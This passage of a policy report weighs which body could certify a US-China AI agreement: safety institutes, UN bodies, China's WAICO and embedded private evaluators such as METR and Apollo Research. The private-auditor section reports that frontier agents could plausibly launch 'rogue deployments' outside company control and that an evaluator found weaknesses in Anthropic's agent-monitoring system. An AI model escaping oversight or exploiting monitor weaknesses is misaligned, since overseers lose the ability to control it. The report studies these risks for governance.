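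AISI also has an interest in keeping its access to American models. Even if its staff were completely fair, Chinese officials could suspect them of avoiding a finding that might prevent AISI from getting the next model.

### China's counterpart

China's nearest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies close to the government. The association mainly represents China in international discussions, while its members do the technical work. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

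The association has no place in the Network, although Chinese researchers and several of the Network's institutes both contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

China's industry ministry is also developing tests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that one of the ministry's research centres was recruiting companies and experts to build a benchmark covering 31 risks. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The Network's second joint test also covered privacy and resistance to jailbreaks, so the two sides could start by comparing methods on those subjects. That would be safe partly because neither subject is close to the dangers that most worry Washington and Beijing.

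### Would a different group of members help?

The Network could admit China. Chinese testers would then help write the methods and could not dismiss them as foreign. The United States would probably object, since CAISI gives countering authoritarian influence as a reason for taking part in the Network. Members might also stop sharing their most sensitive tests if China could see them. Limiting China to work on harmless open models would avoid that problem, but it would not make China more likely to accept a British or American finding about its own laboratories.

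A smaller step would be to pair CAISI with one Chinese institution. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows how this could work, using a joint test by Singapore's and South Korea's institutes. They agreed on the main features of the agent and how to grade it, then separately built two test environments to see whether building them separately changed the results. The tests covered 12 routine office tasks in which an agent might reveal private information.

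American and Chinese testers could do the same with a model that anyone can download. They would compare the digital fingerprints of their copies to confirm that they had the same file, then run the agreed tests separately. If their scores differed by more than chance could explain, they would exchange logs to find out why. Each side would learn how far to trust the other's methods, but this would not produce a certifier, because no third party would decide who was right. The Chinese government would also have to choose a partner for CAISI, since the association is too loosely organized to run a secure test itself.

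The last option is to use only members outside the main American alliances. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom all have defence treaties with the United States, as do most EU countries through NATO. That leaves Singapore and Kenya. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third joint test and checked the Swahili results, but it has never tested frontier models before release. The United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, and it owes China billions of dollars for a railway. A team from these two countries would look more balanced than the whole Network but have much less expertise.

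### The Manchester Compact

Britain has a larger plan that includes both powers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) had reported that the government was preparing to push for international regulation.

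The G20 is a better forum than the Network for reaching China. The US and China both belong to it, as do all the Network's other members except Kenya and Singapore. Britain also got both countries to sign an AI text, the Bletchley Declaration, at its 2023 summit.

But G20 leaders decide by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. A promise of "independent checks" would not give inspectors access to data centres, and each government could satisfy it by choosing its own examiner. Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes stronger wording unlikely. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so AISI's access to models may remain voluntary for some time.

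Disclosure of incidents has the best chance, because Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for them. Britain could propose a common form for such reports, covering what the model did, how long it took anyone to notice and which safeguards were off. AISI's account of its July incident already includes all three.

### A verdict on the Network and AISI

| Criterion | The Network | AISI alone |
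|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Partial pass. Members can run and compare agreed tests, but have not jointly audited a training run | Partial pass. Strong on dangerous-capability tests, with no published record of counting chips or checking training logs |
| Perceived neutrality | Fail in Beijing. China is outside, and the American member openly promotes US interests | Fail in Beijing, and uncertain in Washington, which has already made it wait for models |
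| Security against espionage | Fail for now. Ten governments would have to protect the same secrets | Unproven. It contained the July incident quickly once it noticed, but only after three days |
| Legal authority | Fail. No treaty gives it a right to enter a site or see a model | Fail. Companies grant access voluntarily, and Washington can ask them to stop |

The EU is a partial exception on legal authority. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models on the European market and evaluate them, including American and Chinese ones. That power does not cover models that companies keep for their own use, or data centres in the US or China.

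The Network's members would help a certifier most by supplying tests and trained staff. They could write the "agreed safety tests" with Chinese experts, try them on open models, and publish each test's margin of error. The members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents, the area where they found the most problems in their third exercise.

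## Could the United Nations or China's new AI organisation do it?

China is outside the Network of AI safety institutes, but it and the United States both belong to the United Nations and have permanent seats on its Security Council. The UN also has two new bodies devoted to AI. Another candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States has not joined it.

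### What the UN bodies may do

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both of the UN's new AI bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Security Council are much older.

| Body | Mandate | Staff and money | May it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in one report a year | 40 experts, with help from existing UN staff and voluntary donations | No |
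| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments and others together for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation | No staff of its own, and the same sources of help | No |
| ITU | Coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and set telecommunications standards | Several hundred staff and roughly 160 million Swiss francs a year | No |
| Security Council | Maintain international peace and security | No standing inspectors, but it can create an inspectorate | Yes, if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member vetoes |

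The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can fill at most four seats. The Panel reviews existing research and cannot demand a training log. Its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Panel's first report, published in July. The Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will handle tasks three to eight times as large by the next annual report. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies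 because they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence. Accusing the United States or China of breaking an agreement would politicise it far more.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and all 193 member states were entitled to take part. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and computers) first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary. Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, though the General Assembly could extend it.

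The resolution also confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". That would be awkward for a certifier, because the same data centre can train models for both office workers and an army.

The ITU, a UN agency in Geneva, has more technical experience. Its AI work is mainly setting standards and holding an annual summit, which this year included a workshop on benchmarks. Its members have also chosen leaders from both countries, electing an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, in 2022 to succeed Houlin Zhao of China. But the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission seats heads of state beside executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and Tanner and colleagues name no executive from a Chinese company among its members. Beijing could easily object to an inspectorate run by an agency with such close ties to the companies it would inspect.

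Funding would be a problem for any UN inspectorate. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and China for about 20%, and Washington has fallen far behind on its payments. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that unpaid dues could lead to the organisation's financial collapse.

### Washington's objections and Beijing's case

The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

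The American representative objected on sovereignty grounds and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She added that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, as did Russia and China.

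The United States opposed a body that only reads research, so it would much more strongly oppose a UN inspector with a right to enter laboratories. The vote is consistent with its other positions on international institutions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "centralized control" of AI by international bodies. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the climate science panel that people often compare the new AI Panel to.

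The opposition isn't total or necessarily permanent. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva Dialogue, and under President Biden it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI that passed by consensus in March 2024. The American statement in February also leaves room for a UN role, because it names international peace and security as the UN's proper business. An agreement to stop two nuclear powers from racing each other into an AI disaster would fall under that heading.

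China presents the UN as the proper channel for AI governance. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, calls governing AI a task for all countries and supports talks within the UN on a new international institution. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building by consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In 2025 China and its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, issued a declaration endorsing the UN's "core role" in decisions on AI (GMT8 Press, 2025). Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Iran and Pakistan among the nine states behind the declaration.

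China's argument is about representation. A November commentary in the state newspaper Guangming Daily complained that developing countries have too little say, that AI governance is fragmented, and that certain countries build "digital walls" and exclusive technological circles. China also has a practical reason to prefer the UN, where every country has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are the majority.

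None of this is an offer to admit UN inspectors. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In July 2026 China published a position paper on cyber governance arguing that states should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The United States invokes sovereignty to keep the UN out of AI, and China does so to keep other states out of its technology policy, so either government could use the same argument to turn away an inspector.

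### How a veto would work

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order a state to accept inspection. Its decisions can bind every UN member, and in 1991 it created an inspectorate to disarm Iraq. A decision needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) votes against it. Russia could therefore block an AI inspectorate even if the United States and China both wanted one, and it might ask for something in return for letting it pass.

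Suppose the Council had created one, and its inspectors found that the test certificate for a Chinese data centre was false:

1. The inspectors send their finding to the Council.
2. A member asks for a meeting. This is a procedural question, so nine votes are enough and China cannot veto it. China and Russia lost a vote of this kind in December 2014, when the Council decided by 11 votes to 2 to discuss human rights in North Korea.
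3. Another member proposes a resolution that endorses the finding and orders China to halt the training run. China vetoes it.
4. The General Assembly meets within ten working days to debate the veto, under a rule it adopted in 2022. It can criticise China but cannot compel it to do anything.

The United States could do the same for a data centre in Texas. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but the Council has largely ignored this rule for decades, and the rule does not cover votes on enforcement.

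Both governments would still have the finding after a veto, as long as the inspectors had already sent it to them. The greater danger is that a veto could close the inspectorate. In 2015 the Council set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. Russia vetoed the team's renewal three times in October and November 2017, and the team shut down. The experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea had begun to investigate Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons when Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in March 2024, with China abstaining.

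An AI inspectorate with a one-year mandate would likely get the same treatment after its first unwelcome finding. The founders could prevent this by setting no end date, because closing the inspectorate would then take a new resolution, which the other power could veto. The Iraq inspectors' mandate had no end date, and it outlasted the 2003 invasion by four years.

### An investigation that needs no Council vote

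The UN has one way around the veto. Since 1987, any member state has been able to ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General then picks a team from a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. In September 2013 such a team confirmed that someone had fired rockets containing sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say who.

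The Secretary-General is more acceptable to both powers than most officials, since each can veto any candidate for the job. But a team sent by the Secretary-General still needs the host's permission to enter. The Syrian government itself asked for an investigation in March 2013, but arguments over which sites the team could visit kept it out until August. During a five-month delay, a site with 100,000 AI chips could complete about five runs of 10^26 operations each.

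The General Assembly could create a similar procedure for AI without American or Chinese consent, though neither country would have to admit the investigators. The procedure would be more useful for investigating accidents than for issuing quarterly certificates. If an AI agent damaged hospitals in several countries, for example, both governments might want outside experts to establish which model caused the damage.

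### What WAICO is

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). But UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

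The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan also signed. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, followed on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, and membership had reached 38 by mid-August. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement, making China the first member to do so. Three days later, the foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organisation running and that the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, Xinhua reported.

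These aims have little to do with inspection. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technology and services among WAICO's objectives. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) gives bridging the "AI divide" as a reason for founding it. Developing Telecoms notes that countries can join whatever their values or system of government. None of these accounts, nor the foreign ministry's, mentions a right to enter a data centre, a duty to declare one, or a procedure for settling disputes. As its founders describe it, WAICO would share the IAEA's role of promoting a technology but not its role of inspecting how that technology is used.

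### The draft American letter

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department was drafting a letter that would make countries choose between WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led group that Singapore has joined. According to TechCentral, which carried the report, the department planned to send it to the 35 signatories of an American "AI Opportunity Statement" from June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote, a line also quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Under the draft, members of Pax Silica could not belong to "duplicative initiatives".

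The draft had no date and named neither China nor WAICO. ChinaTechNews reported that it was still unsent in mid-August, and Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) described it as in preparation in early September. The letter would be a change of policy. In January, Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said he did not want a "purity test" for members, because the United States would "quickly run out of friends".

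Kazakhstan was the first country known to have joined both groups. A certifier would want to hire inspectors from countries like Kazakhstan, since neither side could say those countries belonged wholly to the other. If Washington did send the letter and most recipients complied, fewer countries would remain in both groups.

### Who would believe a WAICO certificate?

WAICO's members could in theory add a protocol on inspections. Some would have good reason to want an honest report on China. Vietnam, for instance, disputes islands in the South China Sea with Beijing and would like to know what Chinese military planners may soon have. But few members could judge a frontier training run without Chinese or Russian experts. The inspectors would also live in Shanghai, under the protection of the government they were inspecting, and many would come from countries that depend on Chinese loans or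 technology. Individual inspectors might still do the job honestly, but the organisation seems unlikely to publish a finding of "false" against China, its founder and host.

American officials would therefore learn almost nothing from a favourable certificate. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that a Chinese data centre had broken the agreement, and expected WAICO to report "true" whenever China had complied and 90% of the time when it had not. After a report of "true", they should still put the chance of a violation at about 28%. If they expected the certifier to report "true" for only 20% of violations, the same report would lower that chance to about 8%. They would certainly believe a WAICO finding of "false" about China, but WAICO would be very unlikely to issue one.

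WAICO could not certify the American programs either. The United States is not a member, so the president could not grant WAICO's inspectors immunity by executive order. And no plausible administration would let an organisation that includes Russia and Iran into an American laboratory.

### Definitions, findings and a register

The UN could start by helping governments agree on definitions, well before anyone agrees on inspections. Before their second session, the Dialogue's co-chairs must hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. These could include what counts as a single training run, which the test certificate does not define. The ITU would be better suited to drafting technical wording. At its July summit, a research academy under China's industry ministry invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests of large models. American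 experts could help write such definitions without accepting any UN authority over AI.

The Panel could report on which verification methods work. It already plans a brief on how effective different instruments of AI governance are, and a chapter on counting chips or checking training logs would fit there. If the Panel found that power meters cannot reliably reveal a training run, Washington might still ignore the finding, but neither government could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda, because experts from both countries sit on the Panel.

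A register of declarations is the most promising task. Governments would declare their large data centres and training runs, and the UN would keep the list. Two existing registers show what to expect:

- The ITU records the radio frequencies and orbits that governments claim for their satellites. By the 1990s governments had claimed orbits for so many satellites that they never launched that engineers called them "paper satellites". A register shows what a state has declared, which may differ from what exists.
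- Since the early 1990s, governments have reported their imports and exports of major weapons to a UN arms register. China stopped reporting later that decade because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007. An AI register that listed chips from Taiwan could start the same quarrel.

Secrecy would be easier to manage than with most kinds of inspection, because the UN would not need to hold the declarations. Each government could deposit only a digital fingerprint of its confidential declaration, and a certifier could later compare the fingerprint with the original. This would show whether the government had changed the declaration since the deposit, but not whether the declaration was true.

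### How the UN and WAICO do on the four criteria

| Criterion | The UN | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Fail for now. The Panel has experts but does no tests, and no UN body examines training runs | Fail for now. It is still being set up, and most of its expertise would come from China |
| Perceived neutrality | Good in Beijing, at least for discussion. Poor in Washington, which voted against even a scientific panel | Fail in Washington. Good in Beijing, which founded it |
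| Security against espionage | Fail for inspections. Pass for a register that holds only fingerprints | Fail. Washington would assume that Chinese intelligence could read its files |
| Legal authority | Only the Security Council could compel entry, and either power could veto that | Fail. Its founders have announced no inspection powers, and the United States is not a member |

The UN is the better candidate, mainly because both powers already belong to it and its officials have immunity in both countries. If the two governments set up a UN inspectorate, they should put it in Geneva or Vienna, because the United States controls entry to the UN's headquarters in New York. In August 2025 it refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other Palestinian officials before the General Assembly met. It might do the same to Chinese inspectors after a finding it disliked.

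## Could private auditors do it?

No UN body examines training runs, but private evaluators have started to. In 2026 American AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Accounting and certification firms also have decades of practice checking companies' claims so that others can rely on them. None of these organisations belongs to a government, which might make them easier for the US and China to accept, but also means they need permission to enter a laboratory.

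### What each kind of auditor can examine

| Kind | What it can examine | What it lacks for the test certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | What a model can do, whether it deceives its developers, and how well a company monitors it | Experience of counting chips and accounting for a data centre's work |
| Accounting firms, such as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC | Purchases, stock, electricity bills, and whether a company's records agree with each other | Staff who could recognise a falsified training log |
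| Product-certification companies, such as SGS, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions | Whether a product or a company's procedures meet a written standard | An accepted standard for when a model is dangerous |

Accountants would be useful because they routinely attend stock counts and could check expensive AI chips in the same way. A company hiding 30,000 chips would have to falsify invoices, customs papers, insurance policies and electricity bills so that they all agreed. But accountants can miss even very large misstatements. PwC's mainland Chinese firm approved the accounts of Evergrande, a property developer that had overstated its revenue by about $80 billion over two years. Chinese regulators suspended the firm for six months in 2024.

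Certification companies already offer a certificate for AI, but it covers only a company's management procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. An auditor reads the documents and interviews staff to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The standard doesn't limit what a model can do or require the auditor to test one, so a company that makes spam filters and one whose model can break into banks could hold the same certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, but it did not cover the kind of behaviour that Mythos 5 showed in AISI's tests eighteen months later.

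The non-profit evaluators do examine behaviour. METR, based in Berkeley, California, studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR says one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

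Evaluators used to test a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before release and much of the risk depends on the company's safeguards. The same argument applies to the test certificate, which concerns how a model was made.

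### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. A METR team had started work by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

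OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the systems that control them.

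| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and transcripts |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
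| What the company can remove | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

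METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

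Two of OpenAI's terms would ruin a certifier's work. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told a certifier about an undeclared training run, the company that had hidden the run would then be the one asked to confirm it. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and those are the models a rival government would worry about most. (OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management does see them.)

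Anthropic's terms are better, but METR's first results under close access show how much a company can still hold back. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

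A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The Chinese government would be even less likely to see such evidence than the parliament of a close American ally.

Redactions matter less if the auditor only has to answer "true" or "false". METR's staff effectively acted as an information barrier, since they saw the secrets and passed on a conclusion. This arrangement works only if the recipient trusts their judgement. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a Chinese evaluator might have honestly reached a different conclusion from the same files.

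METR has shown some independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it also said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out.

### Who pays, and who is friends with whom

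An auditor that depends on a client's money has a reason to overlook the client's failings. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. In 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD certified that a mining company's dam at Brumadinho was stable. Four months later the dam burst and killed 270 people. Prosecutors cited emails in which TÜV SÜD's engineers discussed their doubts about the dam and the pressure to keep the mining company's business.

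The consultancy Accenture, which will also embed evaluators at Anthropic, has the same kind of conflict. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so a damaging report could hurt its own business. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

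The non-profits depend less on AI companies for money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR relies mainly on donations and reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. That would pay a hundred inspectors for more than a year at the lower end of frontier AI salaries.

But auditors can be biased even if AI companies don't pay them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has also worked from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. The criticism is fair, though excluding everyone with friends in the industry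 would rule out most people who understand frontier models.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a motive to be tactful even if it is unpaid. Before the autumn agreements, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan 2026).

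The two governments could pay equal shares into a fund for the certifying auditor, and let neither the companies nor either government alone choose that auditor.

### Assurance good enough for a treaty

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing audits. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At each higher level, they have more access and take less on trust. At the fourth, they monitor the company continuously and can detect deliberate deception. This top level is meant to be good enough for agreements between states, but nobody yet knows how to do it. The paper therefore recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

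Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI probably count as the first level, and METR's work at Anthropic may be closer to the second. The test certificate needs the fourth level, because a government that broke an agreement would try to fool the auditor.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to talk about auditing, because companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider can clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify.

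The test certificate avoids part of the problem Cotra raises because it makes one narrow claim, mostly about computation. Her objection still applies to the phrase "agreed safety tests".

### Chinese evaluators

China has many organisations that test AI models, but most are close to the state, like the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's research academy. The more independent bodies include Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and RealAI, a company that sells security testing and was founded by Tsinghua University researchers.

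Chinese companies have some experience of outside testing because the government requires a security assessment of many AI services before companies offer them to the public. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under the technical rules regulators issued in 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and privacy. The assessment doesn't measure how much computation went into the model.

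In November 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform that compares models from Chinese, American and European developers on risks such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It tests models that outsiders can already use or download, so METR could run the same tests from California. No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced giving an outside evaluator the kind of access Anthropic gave METR, so Chinese evaluators have yet to show that they could inspect training records or publish an unwelcome finding about a laboratory that hosts them.

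### The fight over Chinese companies' audits

The United States and China have already had a twenty-year dispute over whether foreigners may check private auditors' work. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors pick some finished audits, read the auditors' working papers, and question the people who wrote them, rather than auditing the companies again.

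China would not let the Board inspect firms on the mainland. It cited sovereignty and state secrets, and from 2009 its rules required auditors to keep the working papers for overseas listings inside the country. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demanded papers for fraud investigations, the big accounting firms' Chinese affiliates replied that handing them over would break Chinese law. The SEC brought a case against the affiliates in 2012, and four of them paid $500,000 each to settle it in 2015. A 2013 agreement on sharing papers for investigations achieved little and did not provide for regular inspections.

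In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December without a recorded vote against it. The Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two. About 260 Chinese companies had American listings at the time, including Alibaba.

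The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. As the Board described it:

- The Board alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors can see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, although they may only view some items, such as personal data, and not keep copies.
- They can interview anyone involved in the audits they select.

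Neither government published the text. China's securities regulator said that the papers would pass through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. An auditor who knew about a fraud might be reluctant to mention it in front of them.

More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In May 2023 the Board reported serious deficiencies in seven of them, where the auditor had approved the accounts or the company's financial controls without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been accurate, and the firms' other audits may have been better, because the Board deliberately picks risky ones to inspect. The Board later fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million after finding that more than a thousand employees had shared answers to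 internal training tests.

In December 2022 the Board declared that it had complete access, which lifted the threat of a trading ban. It continued its inspections in later years and does not appear to have withdrawn that declaration, though it can at any time if China obstructs it. The listings have also become part of a wider dispute. In April 2025 Bessent, who now leads the American side of the AI talks, said everything was on the table when asked about removing Chinese companies from American exchanges.

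### What pressure and Hong Kong achieved

China had refused for years but agreed within two years of the Act. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and because the law set a deadline that officials could not easily waive. An AI agreement has no similar source of pressure. Washington already withholds its best chips, and Chinese AI developers can raise money elsewhere. Two of the best known, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The audit deal was also one-sided, since China did not gain a right to inspect American auditors. In an AI agreement both countries would have to accept inspections, so each side's main leverage would be its willingness to do so.

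Some of the most sensitive files may have gone uninspected. Two weeks before the two sides signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant the Board could not inspect their future audits. A state could similarly avoid inspection of its AI program by moving its most important work from commercial laboratories to a military site outside the agreement.

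Hong Kong helped because it has its own courts and a large financial industry, and its pandemic rules were looser than the mainland's. But it is Chinese territory, so it was only partly a third location. China did not have to send files abroad or admit foreign inspectors to the mainland, and its officials could review the files before they were sent to Hong Kong.

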